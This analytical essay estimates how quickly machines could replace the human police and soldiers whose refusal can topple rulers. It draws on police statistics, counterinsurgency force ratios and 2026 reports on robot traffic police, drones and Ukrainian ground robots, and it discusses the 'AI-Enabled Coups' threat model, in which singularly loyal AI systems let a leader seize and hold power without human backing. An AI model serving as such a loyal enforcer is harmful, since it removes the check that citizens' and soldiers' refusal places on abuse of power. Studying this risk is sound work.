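# How fast robots, drones and sensors could replace human police and soldiers

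## What does replacing human enforcers mean, and why does speed matter?

A state's orders take effect only when people carry them out. Police officers, gendarmes (police with military status), internal troops, prison guards and sometimes ordinary soldiers watch the population, patrol the streets, arrest suspects, guard buildings and prisoners and, in extreme cases, shoot people. Here, "enforcer" means anyone who does this work for a state.

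Human police and soldiers can refuse orders, fail to turn up, let a crowd through or change sides, and a ruler who loses enough of them can't enforce a curfew. Robots, armed drones and sensors could allow enforcement without anyone who might refuse. That would require software good enough to do the work and enough machines to match a whole country's police and troops. Somebody would have to build, ship, charge and repair those machines, so how many years replacement would take depends on factories and workshops as much as on AI.

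### What happens when enforcers refuse

One of the best-documented recent refusals happened in Bangladesh. In the summer of 2024, student-led protests over reserved government jobs grew into a movement to bring down Sheikh Hasina, who had been prime minister for 15 years. Her government arrested over 10,000 people and declared curfews with "shoot-on-sight" orders, according to the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA). On 4 August, clashes across the country killed at least 91 people, and the government announced an indefinite nationwide curfew.

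That evening the army chief, General Waker-Uz-Zaman, held an online meeting with his generals, and they decided that troops would not fire on civilians to enforce the curfew. He then told Hasina's office that his soldiers could not carry out the lockdown. The next day, tens of thousands of people marched into the centre of Dhaka, and Hasina flew to India. This account comes from the Reuters report *Bangladesh army refused to suppress protest, sealing Hasina's fate* (Paul, Kaushik and Ghoshal, 2024), which cites two unnamed serving officers for the decision and an unnamed Indian official for the message. The army's spokesman confirmed only that the meeting took place, and called it routine. But a retired brigadier who defied the curfew told Reuters that the army did not stop him, which fits the account.

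The decision came from the top, but pressure from below seems to have shaped it. Another retired brigadier told Paul and colleagues of "a lot of uneasiness within the troops", who were out on the streets and could see what was happening. Robots would have removed that uneasiness. But if the robots had answered to Zaman, he could still have held them back, so a ruler who wants to rule out refusal has to take the decision to use force away from officers as well as replace the soldiers.

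The more famous but messier case is Leipzig, where the East German authorities meant to prevent the Monday demonstration on 9 October 1989. Hertle's 1999 newspaper article *Mit polizeilichen Mitteln ist dieser Erscheinung nicht mehr zu begegnen* lists about 8,000 police, interior ministry reserves, secret police, workers' militia and soldiers on the state's side, plus some 5,000 party members and officials instructed to argue the demonstrators down. Over 70,000 people marched. At 18:35 the district police chief obtained the interior minister's decision that their forces should protect themselves instead of attacking, and the march passed the main station, where the authorities had planned to break it up.

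Refusal played a part in this. Five militia companies reported at between 40.2 and 58.3 percent of their strength because about half their members had stayed at home or gone over to the other side. But Hertle mainly credits the unexpected size of the crowd, roughly nine marchers for each member of the security forces. Runde Ecke Leipzig's *October 9, 1989*, an account from the city's museum on the secret police, likewise says the police chief proposed a retreat because of the numbers, and *9 October in Leipzig* adds that no order to intervene came from Berlin. Machines would have filled the gaps in the militia companies, but the marchers would still have outnumbered the security forces by about nine to one unless each machine could do the work of several men.

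Enforcers can also split. In October 2025, soldiers of CAPSAT, an army unit on the edge of Madagascar's capital, left their barracks and called on the security forces to "refuse orders to shoot". The German broadcaster DW reported that they clashed with gendarmes before joining the protesters in the city. Two days later, the president had reportedly fled, according to DW's *Madagascar* (2025). One unit was enough to turn the balance of force against him, which suggests that a ruler who has replaced half the force with machines still has good reason to worry about the other half.

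### The claim that machines could end the dependence

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, makes the fullest case that AI could remove this check. It argues that even dictators today need soldiers, civil servants and workers, and that this need spreads power through society. Advanced AI would let leaders replace these people with systems that are "singularly loyal", meaning they follow only one person or a small group. A leader could then stage a coup without winning over any human supporters, and strikes and civil disobedience might no longer hurt the new government, because machines would do the strikers' jobs.

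The claim depends on demanding conditions. Davidson and colleagues have in mind AI that surpasses top human experts at weapons development, strategy and similar fields, which in April 2025 they thought plausible within five or ten years. They assume that such AI can also do physical work, including controlling robots that "fully replace human soldiers", and that armed forces have widely deployed these robots. They grant that building hardware to match people at every task would take significant technical progress. They also cite a rough estimate by Benjamin Todd that a humanoid, a robot with a human-like upper body on legs or wheels, costs about $18 an hour to run, and that this could drop below $1 once production has scaled up. The argument therefore assumes mass production but leaves open how long it would take.

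The argument also depends on robots obeying their leaders. Davidson and colleagues do not expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, and they recommend that developers train them to follow the law and that governments buy military AI from several suppliers. A robot trained this way might refuse to fire on a curfew-breaker, much as Zaman's generals did. The worry is that leaders could push for robots loyal to them and get them, perhaps in a war, when scrutiny is weak.

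The economist Noah Smith raised an earlier version of this worry in a blog post, *The Robot Lords and the end of People Power* (Smith 2014). He argued that guerrilla armies can still defy the strongest states because people with guns are cheap and easy to train, so numbers matter, and ordinary people have the numbers. The version of the essay that Quartz published, *Drones are about to upheave society in a way we haven't seen in 700 years*, puts the turning point at the day when robot armies become "more cost-effective than human infantry", after which tyranny would no longer depend on public opinion. Smith returned to the essay years later in Noahpinion's *The future of war is the future of society* and used the same threshold of autonomous drones that are cheaper than infantry at any scale.

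Cost can help predict when governments will start replacing police and soldiers with robots, but it is a poor guide to when they will finish. A government has a reason to order robots once they cost less than a policeman's wage, but the order may take many years to fill.

### What enforcers do, and which machines would replace them

Police do several jobs that would require very different abilities from a machine. In each job, a machine can assist a human enforcer or take over.

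| Task | What it takes | A machine that assists | A machine that replaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching | Noticing and identifying people | A camera whose pictures an officer reviews | Cameras and software that pick people out with no viewer |
| Patrolling | Presence over a wide area, day and night | A drone that an officer flies ahead of the patrol | A robot that covers the beat and deals with what it meets |
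| Dispersing crowds | Moving many people out of a space | A drone that drops tear gas when its operator decides | Machines that hold a line and advance on their own |
| Arresting | Restraining and moving one unwilling person | A robot that goes through the door before the arrest team | A robot that seizes the person and brings them in |
| Detaining and guarding | Holding people or sites for months | Sensors and remote locks that let fewer guards run a prison | A prison or checkpoint with no guards |
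| Using lethal force | Choosing a target and firing | An armed drone with a remote pilot | An armed machine that selects and fires by itself |

The last two columns differ in whether the job would still get done if every human in the loop went home. A remotely piloted drone still needs its pilot, who is far from the crowd and may find it easier to fire than a soldier in the street would, but who can still refuse. Assistance does reduce the number of people a ruler needs. If one operator can supervise ten patrol robots that replace ten officers, the number of people who could refuse falls from ten to one, and that person has more power than a single officer had.

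A count of the people a government still depends on should include those who support its machines. *Our New Model Robot Armies*, in Small Wars Journal, warns that robot forces built on present technology would need large numbers of highly skilled technicians to keep them running. These technicians are part of the support tail, the people and equipment that transport, repair, charge and supervise the machines. In a hypothetical case, a government that replaced 10,000 riot police with robots and 2,000 mechanics would depend on four fifths fewer people, but the mechanics could still strike. Full replacement would need machines that also do the repairs.

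Machines will probably not take over enforcement tasks in the order that a ruler would like. Killing is physically simple, and a one-way drone, which destroys itself in the attack, can do it. Arrest is hard, because a robot has to overpower a struggling person without crushing them, and then someone or something has to transport and house the prisoner. Bangladesh's government made over 10,000 arrests in a few weeks. A force that could only watch and kill could not have done that, and its only options against a peaceful march or a general strike would be to massacre people or do nothing. It is disputed whether such a force could hold power. Davidson and colleagues point out that small units have carried out successful coups while the rest of the army stood by, although taking a capital is a smaller job than policing a country afterwards.

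### Why the consolidation period is the time that counts

The consolidation period is the time after a seizure of power in which others can still remove the new rulers, because those rulers depend on people who may refuse to obey. Refusal works fast. Zaman's generals met on a Sunday evening and Hasina was in India by Monday afternoon. Building machines to replace the people who may refuse takes longer, and that difference protects the population. Davidson and colleagues describe a coup leader who begins with some human backing and later replaces everyone, including the closest allies, with AI systems. If that replacement takes ten years, the leader has to keep soldiers paid and officers content through any strikes, splits and bad harvests in that time, whereas ten months might give the opposition only one chance to remove the leader.

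A sitting ruler who wants to stop depending on the army faces the same wait, though it doesn't start with a coup. After 15 years in power, Hasina still depended on the army as much as a new ruler would.

Machines already in service on the day of the seizure shorten the period, and Davidson and colleagues expect rivalry between armed forces to put many into service by then. Faster building would shorten it too. They accept that assembling a significant force today is slow and visible and takes many people, but they think AI could change this. A single project's systems might contribute more to military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade, and might then run the factories as well. Research on that scale would produce excellent designs, but a robot also needs motors, gearboxes and batteries, and somebody has to mine the materials, machine the parts and assemble them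 before it can patrol a street. Their argument is most open to question on how far AI can speed up these physical steps.

### Output, stock, availability and doubling time

Output is the number of machines that factories build in a year. Stock is the number built so far, minus those that have worn out or been lost. Availability is the share of machines that are working and charged at a given moment, since some will always be charging or waiting for a part. Doubling time is how long yearly output takes to double.

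Suppose a country builds 10,000 patrol robots in the first year and doubles its output every year. Suppose also that a fifth of the stock wears out each year, starting the year after delivery, and that 70 percent of the remaining robots are available at any given time. These numbers are invented.

| Year | Output | Worn out | Stock at year's end | Working and charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 7,000 |
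| 2 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 28,000 | 19,600 |
| 3 | 40,000 | 5,600 | 62,400 | 43,680 |
| 4 | 80,000 | 12,480 | 129,920 | 90,944 |

By the end of the fourth year, the factories have built 150,000 robots, of which about 91,000 are ready for use, so cumulative production overstates the force by about 65 percent. If output instead doubles every two years, with everything else the same, the stock is about 58,000 after four years and doesn't reach 126,000 until the end of the sixth.

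The estimate starts with the number of enforcers a state uses, which varies widely between countries. Multiplying this by the replacement ratio, the number of machines the state must own for each enforcer they replace, gives the stock it needs. If one enforcer's job takes 1.75 working machines at any moment and availability is 70 percent, the state must own 2.5. Present output sets the starting point, the doubling time sets the growth, and wear and repair determine how much of each year's output only replaces losses. The answer is the first year in which the stock reaches the requirement. With 50,000 enforcers and a ratio of 2.5, the state needs 125,000 machines, which takes four years if output doubles yearly and six if it doubles every two years. With twice as many enforcers, it would take five years and eight. As long as growth holds, doubling the requirement delays the date by about one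 doubling time, so an error in the number of enforcers changes the estimate less than an error in how fast factories can expand or when they must stop expanding.

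## How many human enforcers does a state use?

Police are the easiest enforcers to count because many governments report their numbers to the United Nations. Researchers usually express these numbers as officers per 100,000 inhabitants. The last column of the table shows how many officers each country's rate would give a population of 50 million, the size of the example country used from here on.

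| Country | Police per 100,000 | Date of the figure | Police in a country of 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahrain | 1,867 | 2006 or earlier | 933,500 |
| Russia | 565 | 2014 or earlier | 282,300 |
| Italy | 467 | 2014 or earlier | 233,600 |
| Australia | 304 | 2002 | 152,100 |
| United States | 230 | 1993 | 115,000 |
| Canada | 186 | 2002 | 93,100 |
| Singapore | 170 | 2020s | 85,000 |

The Bahraini rate comes from *International Statistics on Crime and Justice* (Harrendorf, Heiskanen and Malby, 2010), a volume of UN survey results. The Russian and Italian rates come from a newspaper item, *Russia is the most heavily policed country in the world* (Washtell, 2014), which uses data from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC). The Australian and Canadian rates come from UNODC's *Eighth United Nations Survey of Crime Trends*. The American rate comes from *Force Requirements in Stability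 Operations* (Quinlivan, 1995), and the Singaporean rate comes from the *Handout on law and order statistics* by Singapore's Ministry of Law.

Washtell's headline needs a qualification. Bahrain, Brunei and Kuwait all reported more than 1,000 police per 100,000 people to earlier UN surveys, and her data did not cover Belarus, North Korea or Uzbekistan. The governments that rely most on their enforcers may well be the least willing to report how many they have.

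Most of these figures are also old. Our World in Data's *Police officers per 1,000 people* (2023) still ends in 2015. Hong Kong had 451 officers per 100,000 people in Washtell's data and 360 in the Singaporean handout. The force may have shrunk, or the two sources may have counted different people. But police rates usually change slowly. In the UN surveys up to 2006, the typical yearly change was about zero. Turkey was an exception. Its rate grew by 7.4 percent a year for eleven years and more than doubled. So a government that wants far more human police can get them in about a decade.

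### The median of about 300

The often-quoted median of about 300 police per 100,000 people comes from Stefan Harrendorf and Paul Smit's chapter on police in a 2010 volume by Harrendorf and colleagues. The chapter uses governments' answers to UN questionnaires up to 2006 and leaves out countries with fewer than 100,000 people. The exact median was 303.3. The mean was higher, at 341.8, because a few very heavily policed states raise it. The median gives every country the same weight, so Malta counts as much as India.

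Regional medians ranged from 187 police per 100,000 people in Africa to 436 in the Near and Middle East, which would give the example country about 93,000 to 218,000 police. Only four countries reported fewer than 100 per 100,000, and Harrendorf and Smit dismiss the two lowest, Venezuela (16) and Syria (10), as incomplete counts. They suspect that every country needs some minimum number of police. If that minimum is about 100 per 100,000, the example country would need at least about 50,000.

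They also found that population alone accounts for about 87 percent of the variation in police numbers between countries. This is weak evidence for the rule, because populations in the data range from a few hundred people to over a billion, and almost any sensible rule would fit well across that range. The estimate for a particular country can still be several times too high or too low. A state's own police count is therefore a better starting point, and 300 is useful only when there is no count.

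### Enforcers outside the police count

The UN questionnaire defines police as people in public agencies whose main work is to prevent, detect and investigate crime and to catch offenders. Governments interpret this differently, so a national total may or may not include gendarmes, border guards, customs officers, military police, secret police, reserves and cadets, according to Harrendorf and Smit. Some governments count people employed and others count budgeted posts. The totals exclude private security guards.

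Troops whose main job is to put down unrest don't fit the definition well. Two of the largest such forces are China's People's Armed Police, which the Communist Party's military leadership commands, and Russia's National Guard (Rosgvardia), which Vladimir Putin created in 2016 from interior ministry troops and riot police and put directly under the president. Rough outside estimates commonly give about half a million people for the Chinese force and somewhat over 300,000 for the Russian one. If they are about right, the People's Armed Police adds only some 36 enforcers per 100,000 Chinese, while Rosgvardia adds more than 200 per 100,000 Russians. Adding Rosgvardia to the 565 in the table could count some people twice, because that figure dates from when the interior ministry still ran these troops and may include some of them. Russia could therefore have anywhere from about 565 to about 800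 enforcers per 100,000 people.

Prison staff, who include cooks and therapists as well as guards, are counted separately from police. The median in the UN data was 51 prison staff per 100,000 people, and national rates ranged from 2.4 in Nepal to 160 in Colombia. At the median rates, police and prison staff together come to 354 per 100,000 people, or 177,000 in the example country.

A ruler in trouble also calls on people whom police statistics don't count, such as the workers' militia in Leipzig. A rate of 300 police per 100,000 people describes a fairly calm country, and is a poor guide to how many enforcers a government needs when large parts of the population stop obeying.

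### The security force ratio

For that situation, military planners use the security force ratio, the number of security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants, counting soldiers, paramilitaries and police together. Much of the military literature calls it force density or troop density.

Planners once counted troops per guerrilla instead, and many believed it took ten or twelve soldiers to tie down one. Richard Clutterbuck, who had served in the British campaign in Malaya, called this nonsense. Robert Thompson, another British veteran of Malaya, later claimed that a journalist had invented the rule, according to the Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* (2016).

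James Quinlivan, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that works for the US military, made the case for counting inhabitants. He argued that most of the force in such a campaign never chases guerrillas. It stays among the population to protect people from the insurgents and to stop them from helping the insurgents. The amount of that work depends on how many people there are to protect and control. To give a sense of scale, Quinlivan collected past cases:

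| Case | Security forces | Population | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US zone of occupied Germany, after October 1945 | One constable per 450 Germans | | 2.2 |
| UN mission in Cambodia | about 20,000 | 9.1 million | 2.2 |
| Indian Punjab, early 1990s | 115,000 | 20.2 million | 5.7 |
| US intervention in the Dominican Republic, 1965 | 24,000 | 3.6 million | 6.6 |
| Malaya, 1952 | 111,000 | 5.5 million | about 20 |
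| Northern Ireland, over 25 years | 32,000 | 1.6 million | about 20 |

The figure of 20 per 1,000 appears in the table only for two British campaigns. Quinlivan called his cases "suggestive rather than definitive" and warned that the forces in them did not always win, though later accounts often cite his article as concluding that success requires 20 per 1,000. The table shows how many people governments sent, which may be more or fewer than they needed.

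The ratio also depends on which forces one counts. Malaya's would be about 58 if it included all 210,000 members of the part-time Home Guard. Cambodia's would rise from 2.2 to about 9 if it included the 60,000 local police whom the UN supervised.

The ratio became US military doctrine during the Iraq war. In 2003 Quinlivan applied 20 per 1,000 to 25 million Iraqis and got 500,000 foreign troops. The US Army's chief of staff, Eric Shinseki, told Congress that the occupation would need several hundred thousand, and the deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, publicly contradicted him. After the occupation went badly, the Army and Marine Corps put the ratio in their 2006 counterinsurgency manual, with 20 to 25 per 1,000 as the usual range and 20 as the usual minimum. The joint manual of 2009 kept the idea of a ratio but dropped the number, and by 2014 the revised manuals contained neither,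 as the Dupuy Institute recounts.

### What the statistical tests found

After the US and British governments paid for better data, several teams tested whether the ratio predicts who wins. *Manpower and Counterinsurgency* (Woodford, 2016) surveys their results. Woodford works with the Dupuy Institute, which favours a rival measure, so his judgements about which teams are right deserve some caution.

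The result most favourable to the rule comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon. *Force Sizing for Stability Operations* (Kneece, Adesnik and colleagues, 2010) analysed 41 counterinsurgency campaigns and estimated a 50 percent chance of success at 16 per 1,000 and 75 percent at 40. The researchers accepted 20 as a minimum but thought a government that wants to be confident of success may need 40 to 50.

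They got this result partly because they divided the troops by the population of the area where the fighting took place, which gives much higher ratios than dividing by the whole country's population, and because they counted an indecisive war as a success. Their counts are also inconsistent, since they report four losses among the campaigns above 20 per 1,000 in one place, but their figures for the bands from 20 to 40 and above 40 imply seven. I would trust the direction of their finding more than the percentages.

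In a 2011 study summarised by Woodford, Jeffrey Friedman started from 173 insurgencies since the First World War and found no support for a threshold at 20 troops per 1,000 inhabitants. More troops per inhabitant in the area of operations was associated with more success, but a sixteenfold increase, from 5 to 80 per 1,000, raised the chance of success by less than 15 percent. At the US Army's Center for Army Analysis, Justine Blaho and Lisa Kaiser tested 34 variables on 74 cases and dropped the security force ratio because it had no significant correlation with the outcome.

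*A Historical Basis for Force Requirements in Counterinsurgency* (Goode, 2010) describes other work at the same centre on how many troops it takes to reverse a rise in violence. Goode finds that more violent insurgencies need larger forces, and that forces with a higher share of local personnel can be smaller. Woodford gives the centre's lower limit as 2.8 per 1,000 inhabitants, about the strength of an ordinary police force. At the other extreme, Goode notes that Russia had more than 150 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants in Chechnya in 2003.

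The rival measure is the number of troops per insurgent. The Dupuy Institute analysed 83 cases and found that governments with more than ten troops per insurgent nearly always won. Against broadly popular insurgencies, however, governments lost every time they had five or fewer troops per insurgent, and won only three quarters of the time with ten or more. A million enforcers facing a popular rising would have at least ten per insurgent only if no more than 100,000 people took up arms, which is one inhabitant in 500 in a country of 50 million. Kneece and colleagues reject this measure because nobody has reliable counts of insurgents. Planners also cannot know the number of insurgents before a rising starts, whereas they do know the population.

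So 20 per 1,000 fairly describes some large, long campaigns, but there is no good evidence that anything special happens at that number. It is still useful as a plausible estimate of a very large demand for enforcers.

### When the territory is the ruler's own

Many of the campaigns behind the ratio involved foreign or colonial troops, and a ruler at home should need fewer people. Domestic forces already speak the language and don't have to be shipped in and rotated out as foreign troops do. Quinlivan calculated that holding a city of one million at 10 per 1,000 could take about a quarter of the US Army's regular infantry battalions at a time, so every infantry soldier would have served there within two years. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies*, a study of past campaigns, also finds that domestic campaigns need a lower ratio than campaigns abroad.

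Punjab is the closest of Quinlivan's cases to a ruler policing their own country, since India was fighting Sikh militants inside its borders. India used 5.7 enforcers per 1,000 people, which would mean 285,000 in the example country. Human rights organisations documented hundreds of disappearances and summary executions in Punjab, so gentler methods don't explain the lower number.

Unrest is also rarely spread evenly. If a fifth of the example country is contested, controlling the 10 million people there takes 200,000 enforcers at 20 per 1,000, and policing the other 40 million takes 120,000 police at 300 per 100,000. The total of 320,000 is less than a third of what the state would need if the whole country were contested.

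The ratio is also too optimistic for a ruler at home, because planners who use it assume that the people they count will obey. That is reasonable for British soldiers in Malaya, but a conscript who has to police his own town may have friends in the crowd. A ruler who expects half the force to stay away, as happened in some of the Leipzig militia companies, must employ two people for each one needed on the street. Machines that always obeyed wouldn't need this margin, so a ruler might not have to replace every human employed.

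The ratio also depends on what counts as winning. Kneece and colleagues count a government as successful if insurgents don't defeat it militarily. Goode points out that France in Algeria and Portugal in Mozambique and Guinea-Bissau won militarily and still had to grant independence. Hasina fell without any insurgent army defeating hers. The ratio may give a rough idea of how many people it takes to contain an armed insurgency, but nobody has tested it against general strikes or unarmed marches, which may be the greater danger to a ruler.

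### Why one post takes about five people

All these figures count people on the payroll, most of whom are off duty at any given moment. An on-duty post is one position that somebody must fill around the clock, such as a guard at a ministry gate. Filling it takes 168 hours of work a week, so if each officer works 40 hours, the post needs 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 people even if nobody misses a shift.

If each officer is away for eight weeks a year (five for holidays, two for training and one for illness), that leaves 44 working weeks out of 52. The post then needs 4.2 × 52 ÷ 44 = 4.96 people, or about five. If it always needs two officers on duty, it takes ten.

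The number of officers needed to staff one post around the clock depends on working conditions. It is about four with a 48-hour week and six weeks of absence a year, and nearly six with a 36-hour week and ten weeks of absence. In an emergency, a government can cancel all leave and order 60-hour weeks, which cuts the number to 2.8. The same force can then keep about three quarters more people on duty than usual, though probably not for long, since exhausted officers make mistakes and some will stop turning up.

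Only about one in five police officers is at work at an average moment. In a force of 150,000, that is about 30,000 officers, with more by day and fewer at night, and some of them are at desks.

### Three targets for a country of 50 million

The smallest target is a core force that protects the regime. It guards the presidential palace, ministries, broadcasters, telephone exchanges and main barracks, and keeps a reserve that can move quickly. I know of no dataset that gives its size, so I assume 25,000 people. That is enough to fill 5,000 posts, for example 50 at each of 60 sites and 2,000 for the reserve. It is also about three times the force that East Germany assembled for one evening in Leipzig. This figure does not show whether so few people could hold a country.

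For ordinary policing, the target uses the rounded UN median of 300 per 100,000 people. For contested territory, it uses 20 per 1,000 everywhere at once, which is deliberately high, but not impossible. Kneece and colleagues put the forces in Iraq at 20 per 1,000 across the whole country at the peak of the 2007 "surge", when the United States sent extra troops, counting American, allied and Iraqi forces together.

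| Target | Arithmetic | Enforcers | On duty at an average moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core that protects the regime | Assumption | 25,000 | 5,000 |
| Ordinary policing | 50,000,000 ÷ 100,000 × 300 | 150,000 | 30,000 |
| Contested territory | 50,000,000 ÷ 1,000 × 20 | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |

To adapt the estimate to a particular country, readers can substitute its population and rates. The police target could reasonably be anywhere from 93,000 to 218,000, the range of the regional medians. The target for contested territory is less certain. When Kneece and colleagues projected force needs for 54 countries, their methods gave answers that differed by a factor of two or more.

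The largest target is 40 times the smallest, or a little over five doublings. With the same number of machines per enforcer, the largest would take about five years longer to reach than the smallest if output doubled every year, and more than ten years longer if output doubled every two years.

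## How many machines would take the place of one enforcer?

The targets of 25,000, 150,000 and 1,000,000 enforcers are numbers of people. Converting them into numbers of machines requires a replacement ratio, which depends on which parts of the job a machine can do, how many hours a day it can work, and how many people must still accompany or supervise it. Police forces and armies already use enough robots to provide some evidence on each point, but most of the figures come from the companies that sell the machines or the forces that chose them.

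### Traffic robots in Hangzhou

The best-documented police robots work at road junctions in Hangzhou, in eastern China. SUPCON Information, a local company, has had 15 there since May 2026. According to Reuters' *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026), each is 1.88 metres tall, weighs 98 kilograms and moves on wheels. It warns e-bike riders without helmets and pedestrians who cross against the signal, and it moves its arms in time with the traffic lights. It has no gun and no power to arrest anyone.

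Most of the performance figures come from SUPCON, which told Reuters that the robots work from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. without remote control and recognise violations with more than 95 percent accuracy. It also said they had issued over 170,000 warnings and helped cut monthly cases of helmetless riding and stop-line violations by more than 40 percent. Reuters could not verify the figures, and the Hangzhou traffic police did not respond to its questions. Even if the drop is real, it could have other causes, such as more officers at the same junctions.

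SUPCON says nearly 50 such robots work in about eight cities, and it expects close to 200 by the end of 2026. That same week, 赵 and 何 (2026) reported traffic robots in more than 20 cities in *交警机器人在20多个城市上岗，现场看它如何指挥交通*, a video report for China's Science and Technology Daily. Their count is presumably higher because it includes other makers' machines.

LaPresse's *Cina, i robot vigili urbani diventano sempre più "intelligenti"* (2026) cites the city's traffic police as saying that the robots had discouraged 230,000 violations by September, and that pressure on staff at the main junctions had fallen by 30 to 50 percent during peak hours. LaPresse does not explain how the police measured pressure, so the figure can't be turned into a number of officers.

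The warnings allow a rough check on working hours. Kok (2026), in *Could ‘robo-cops’ replace some traffic police roles in China?* for Singapore's Straits Times, reported that the Hangzhou robots gave 11,897 warnings in their first three days, one every minute and 43 seconds. These figures are consistent only if the rate is per robot, which would mean the 15 robots worked about 340 hours in total, or 7.6 hours a day each. Kok says they can operate continuously for eight to nine hours a day, less than the 11 hours SUPCON described to Reuters.

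In late June, People's Daily's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026) reported a total of 647.7 hours of service. That is 8.6 hours a day for each of the 15 robots if spread over the five-day May holiday, but less than one hour a day if spread over the eight weeks from 1 May, so the total probably covers only the holiday. If there were still 15 robots in September, the 230,000 warnings issued by then average about 108 a day for each robot, compared with 264 a day in the first three days. Either the robots worked shorter hours after the holiday or they met fewer offenders.

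When a rider ignores three reminders from a Chinese traffic robot, the robot sends a record to a police warning centre, according to People's Daily. Popa (2026) explains in *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you* that an officer there decides what happens next, and that the robot does not fine or detain anyone. Popa adds that Chinese law gives coercive powers to officers, not equipment. A ruler could change that law in a day, but the robots would still be unable to physically hold a rider.

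### Robot patrols elsewhere

Shenzhen, in southern China, uses a wider variety of machines. A robot police station in its Bantian area has humanoids, wheeled robots, robot dogs, drones and driverless patrol cars, according to NDTV Profit's *Robots Join China's Police Force As Autonomous Machines Take On Street Patrols* (2026). They patrol, look for suspicious behaviour and receive emergency alerts. One humanoid on patrol there is 1.38 metres tall and weighs about 40 kilograms, roughly the size of an eleven-year-old. The authorities say the robots should assist officers, not replace them. *Роботи-поліцейські почали патрулювати вулиці Шеньчженя*, from the Ukrainian news site Фраза, found nothing in the announcement to suggest that the robots may detain people or use force.

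Officials sometimes describe a more ambitious aim. In March, Xinhua's *Robotic traffic police commander debuts in south China's Shenzhen* (2026) praised an earlier Bantian robot for "substituting technology for police manpower", and reported that the local government might extend such trials to alcohol checkpoints and first response to accidents.

Reports from later in 2026 describe robots in more places and with better hardware, but the division of work between robots and officers is much the same. In Changsha, a pilot robot directs traffic and calls officers to accidents and quarrels, according to HuffPost Greece's *Ρομπότ τροχονόμος στη Κίνα*. A legged humanoid patrolled preset routes at the Hangzhou Marathon on 1 November, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon* (2026). Dubai's police have shown a driverless patrol car that recognises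 wanted faces and number plates and alerts the operations room so that officers can act, according to Gulf News' *Dubai Police robot patrol can identify wanted people and vehicles* (2026).

### Drones that arrive before officers

American police have put more effort into drones that fly to an emergency call ahead of a patrol car. By February 2026, over 1,000 public safety agencies, including fire services, had the federal waivers needed to run such programmes, though many had yet to start, according to Techdirt's *Hundreds Of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across The Country* (2026).

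Cincinnati offers a rare measure of how much work police drones save. By March 2026 its police had 25 drones covering about 90 percent of the city. Kristen Cosgrove, the department's chief of staff, said that 21 percent of the time an officer no longer had to go to the call, for example because the crashed cars had already left. Police1's *The hidden return on DFR* (2026) reports this from a conference session sponsored by Skydio, a drone maker. If the percentage refers to calls that drones attended, it took about five flights to save one trip. The department had also taken officers off patrol to fly the drones, so the net saving in people was smaller than the percentage suggests and may have been zero at first.

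The number of drones per pilot makes a large difference to how many officers drones could replace. Dallas has eight docks on fire station roofs, and police officers choose the calls and fly the drones, according to Police1's *Inside Dallas PD's Drone as First Responder program*. TechSpot's *First-responder drones are spreading rapidly across the US* (2026) describes newer systems that launch by themselves and let one operator oversee several drones. Under either arrangement, a drone still "cannot make an arrest, secure a scene, or put hands on a patient", as the defence lawyer Brandon Henderson says in Fernández's *Called 911?*. When St. Louis used its new drones to look for a missing boy, an officer on the ground found him.

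### Ground robots in Ukraine

Ukraine's army uses far more ground robots than any police force. Its robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, over four times as many as in January, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). The vast majority were supply runs, so the robots mostly replace drivers and porters, who do dangerous work near the front but don't hold ground or control anyone.

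Commanders want robots to do more. Andrii Biletsky, who leads Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps, predicted in March that robots would replace a third of the infantry on the line of contact, according to Armed Forces Press. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, wrote that machines increasingly hold the front line, but that an attack using only machines went badly. Russian drones stopped that attack, Axe (2026) reported in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*.

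The machines also need people to operate them. In November, a Ukrainian unit reported the first combat mission in which a ground robot drove itself, covering nearly 20 kilometres along a route that soldiers had scanned in advance. The robot still had operators, but the software freed them to watch for mines and ambushes, according to UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026).

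Losing machines can also force people back into the work. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) reports a Ukrainian claim that Russia has had to put soldiers and armoured vehicles back on supply runs. The figure of 4,000 is doubtful, because the Ukrainian General Staff's separate tally since 2022 is only 3,213. Patrol robots in a city would face far less firepower, but a ruler would still need people in reserve in case the machines failed.

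### Which tasks machines can do

The table pairs enforcement tasks with machines that police or soldiers already use. Traffic duty and indoor searches have their own rows because there is better evidence on them than on patrol in general.

| Task | What machines do now | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | Recognise faces, number plates and simple offences, then alert an officer | Do most of it outdoors |
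| Traffic duty | Signal, warn and report | Do the routine part |
| Patrolling | Follow set routes or fly to calls | Help |
| Dispersing crowds | Film, broadcast messages, drop tear gas when an operator decides | Help |
| Searching buildings | Go in first and send back pictures | Help |
| Arresting | Identify the person and give spoken orders | Cannot do it |
| Detaining and guarding | Raise alarms, lock doors, carry prisoners who cooperate | Help |
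| Using lethal force | Fire or explode, usually at a target that a person chose | Do the physical part |

Making an **arrest** means finding the right person, reaching them, ordering them to stop, restraining them, searching them, taking them to a vehicle and handing them over. Machines can do the first three steps and some of the transport. Restraining and searching someone requires two hands, a sense of touch and the balance to cope with a person who pushes back. Kok cites an April 2026 report by the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, which found that Chinese humanoids still struggle with fine manipulation and hand-eye coordination, and that most of them follow a programme or a remote operator. A humanoid running a pop-up café in Beijing needed a person to add the ice cubes.

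Strength is a smaller obstacle than control. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, says its H2-X humanoid could lift the front of a car with its bare hands, according to Global Times. A ruler who doesn't mind machines breaking people's arms could accept cruder control, but seriously injured prisoners need doctors and guards, and the injuries could lead more people to protest.

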